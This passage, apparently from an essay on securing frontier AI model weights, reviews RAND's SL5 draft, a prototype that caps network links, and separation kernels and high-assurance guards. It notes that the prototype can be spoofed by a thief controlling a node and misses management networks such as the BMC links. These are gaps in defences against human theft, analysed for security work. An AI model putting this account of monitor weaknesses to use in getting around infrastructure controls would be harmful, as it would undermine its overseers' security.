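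However, a fixed set small enough to prevent frontier training cannot contain a frontier training run, so protecting the weights of such a run would require a set as large as the job. The prototype is also easy to spoof, as its designers acknowledge, because it runs on the machines it is supposed to monitor. It monitored only the main network adapter and the links inside each node, not management networks such as the one that connects the BMCs. A thief in control of a node could defeat it, so separate hardware at the border would have to enforce the limit.

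None of this work treats separation kernels or a formally assured fabric as necessary for security. RAND defines SL5 by the attacker a system must withstand and offers its lists of measures as guidance, so a company could meet the definition without following them. The fixed-set proposal needs only a reliable limit on links. Guo and Tomlinson do not mention separation kernels, and neither do Thiergart and colleagues. But the SL5 draft's omission of separation kernels is not a rejection of them, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and will eventually build on existing US government requirements.

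The SL5 draft comes closest to MILS in a passage reproduced from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The passage gives "high-assurance guards" as an example of products with stronger control over information flows. These guards are trusted filters between networks, much like Rushby's censor or the log gateway. The passage adds that ordinary commercial products generally do not offer such capabilities.
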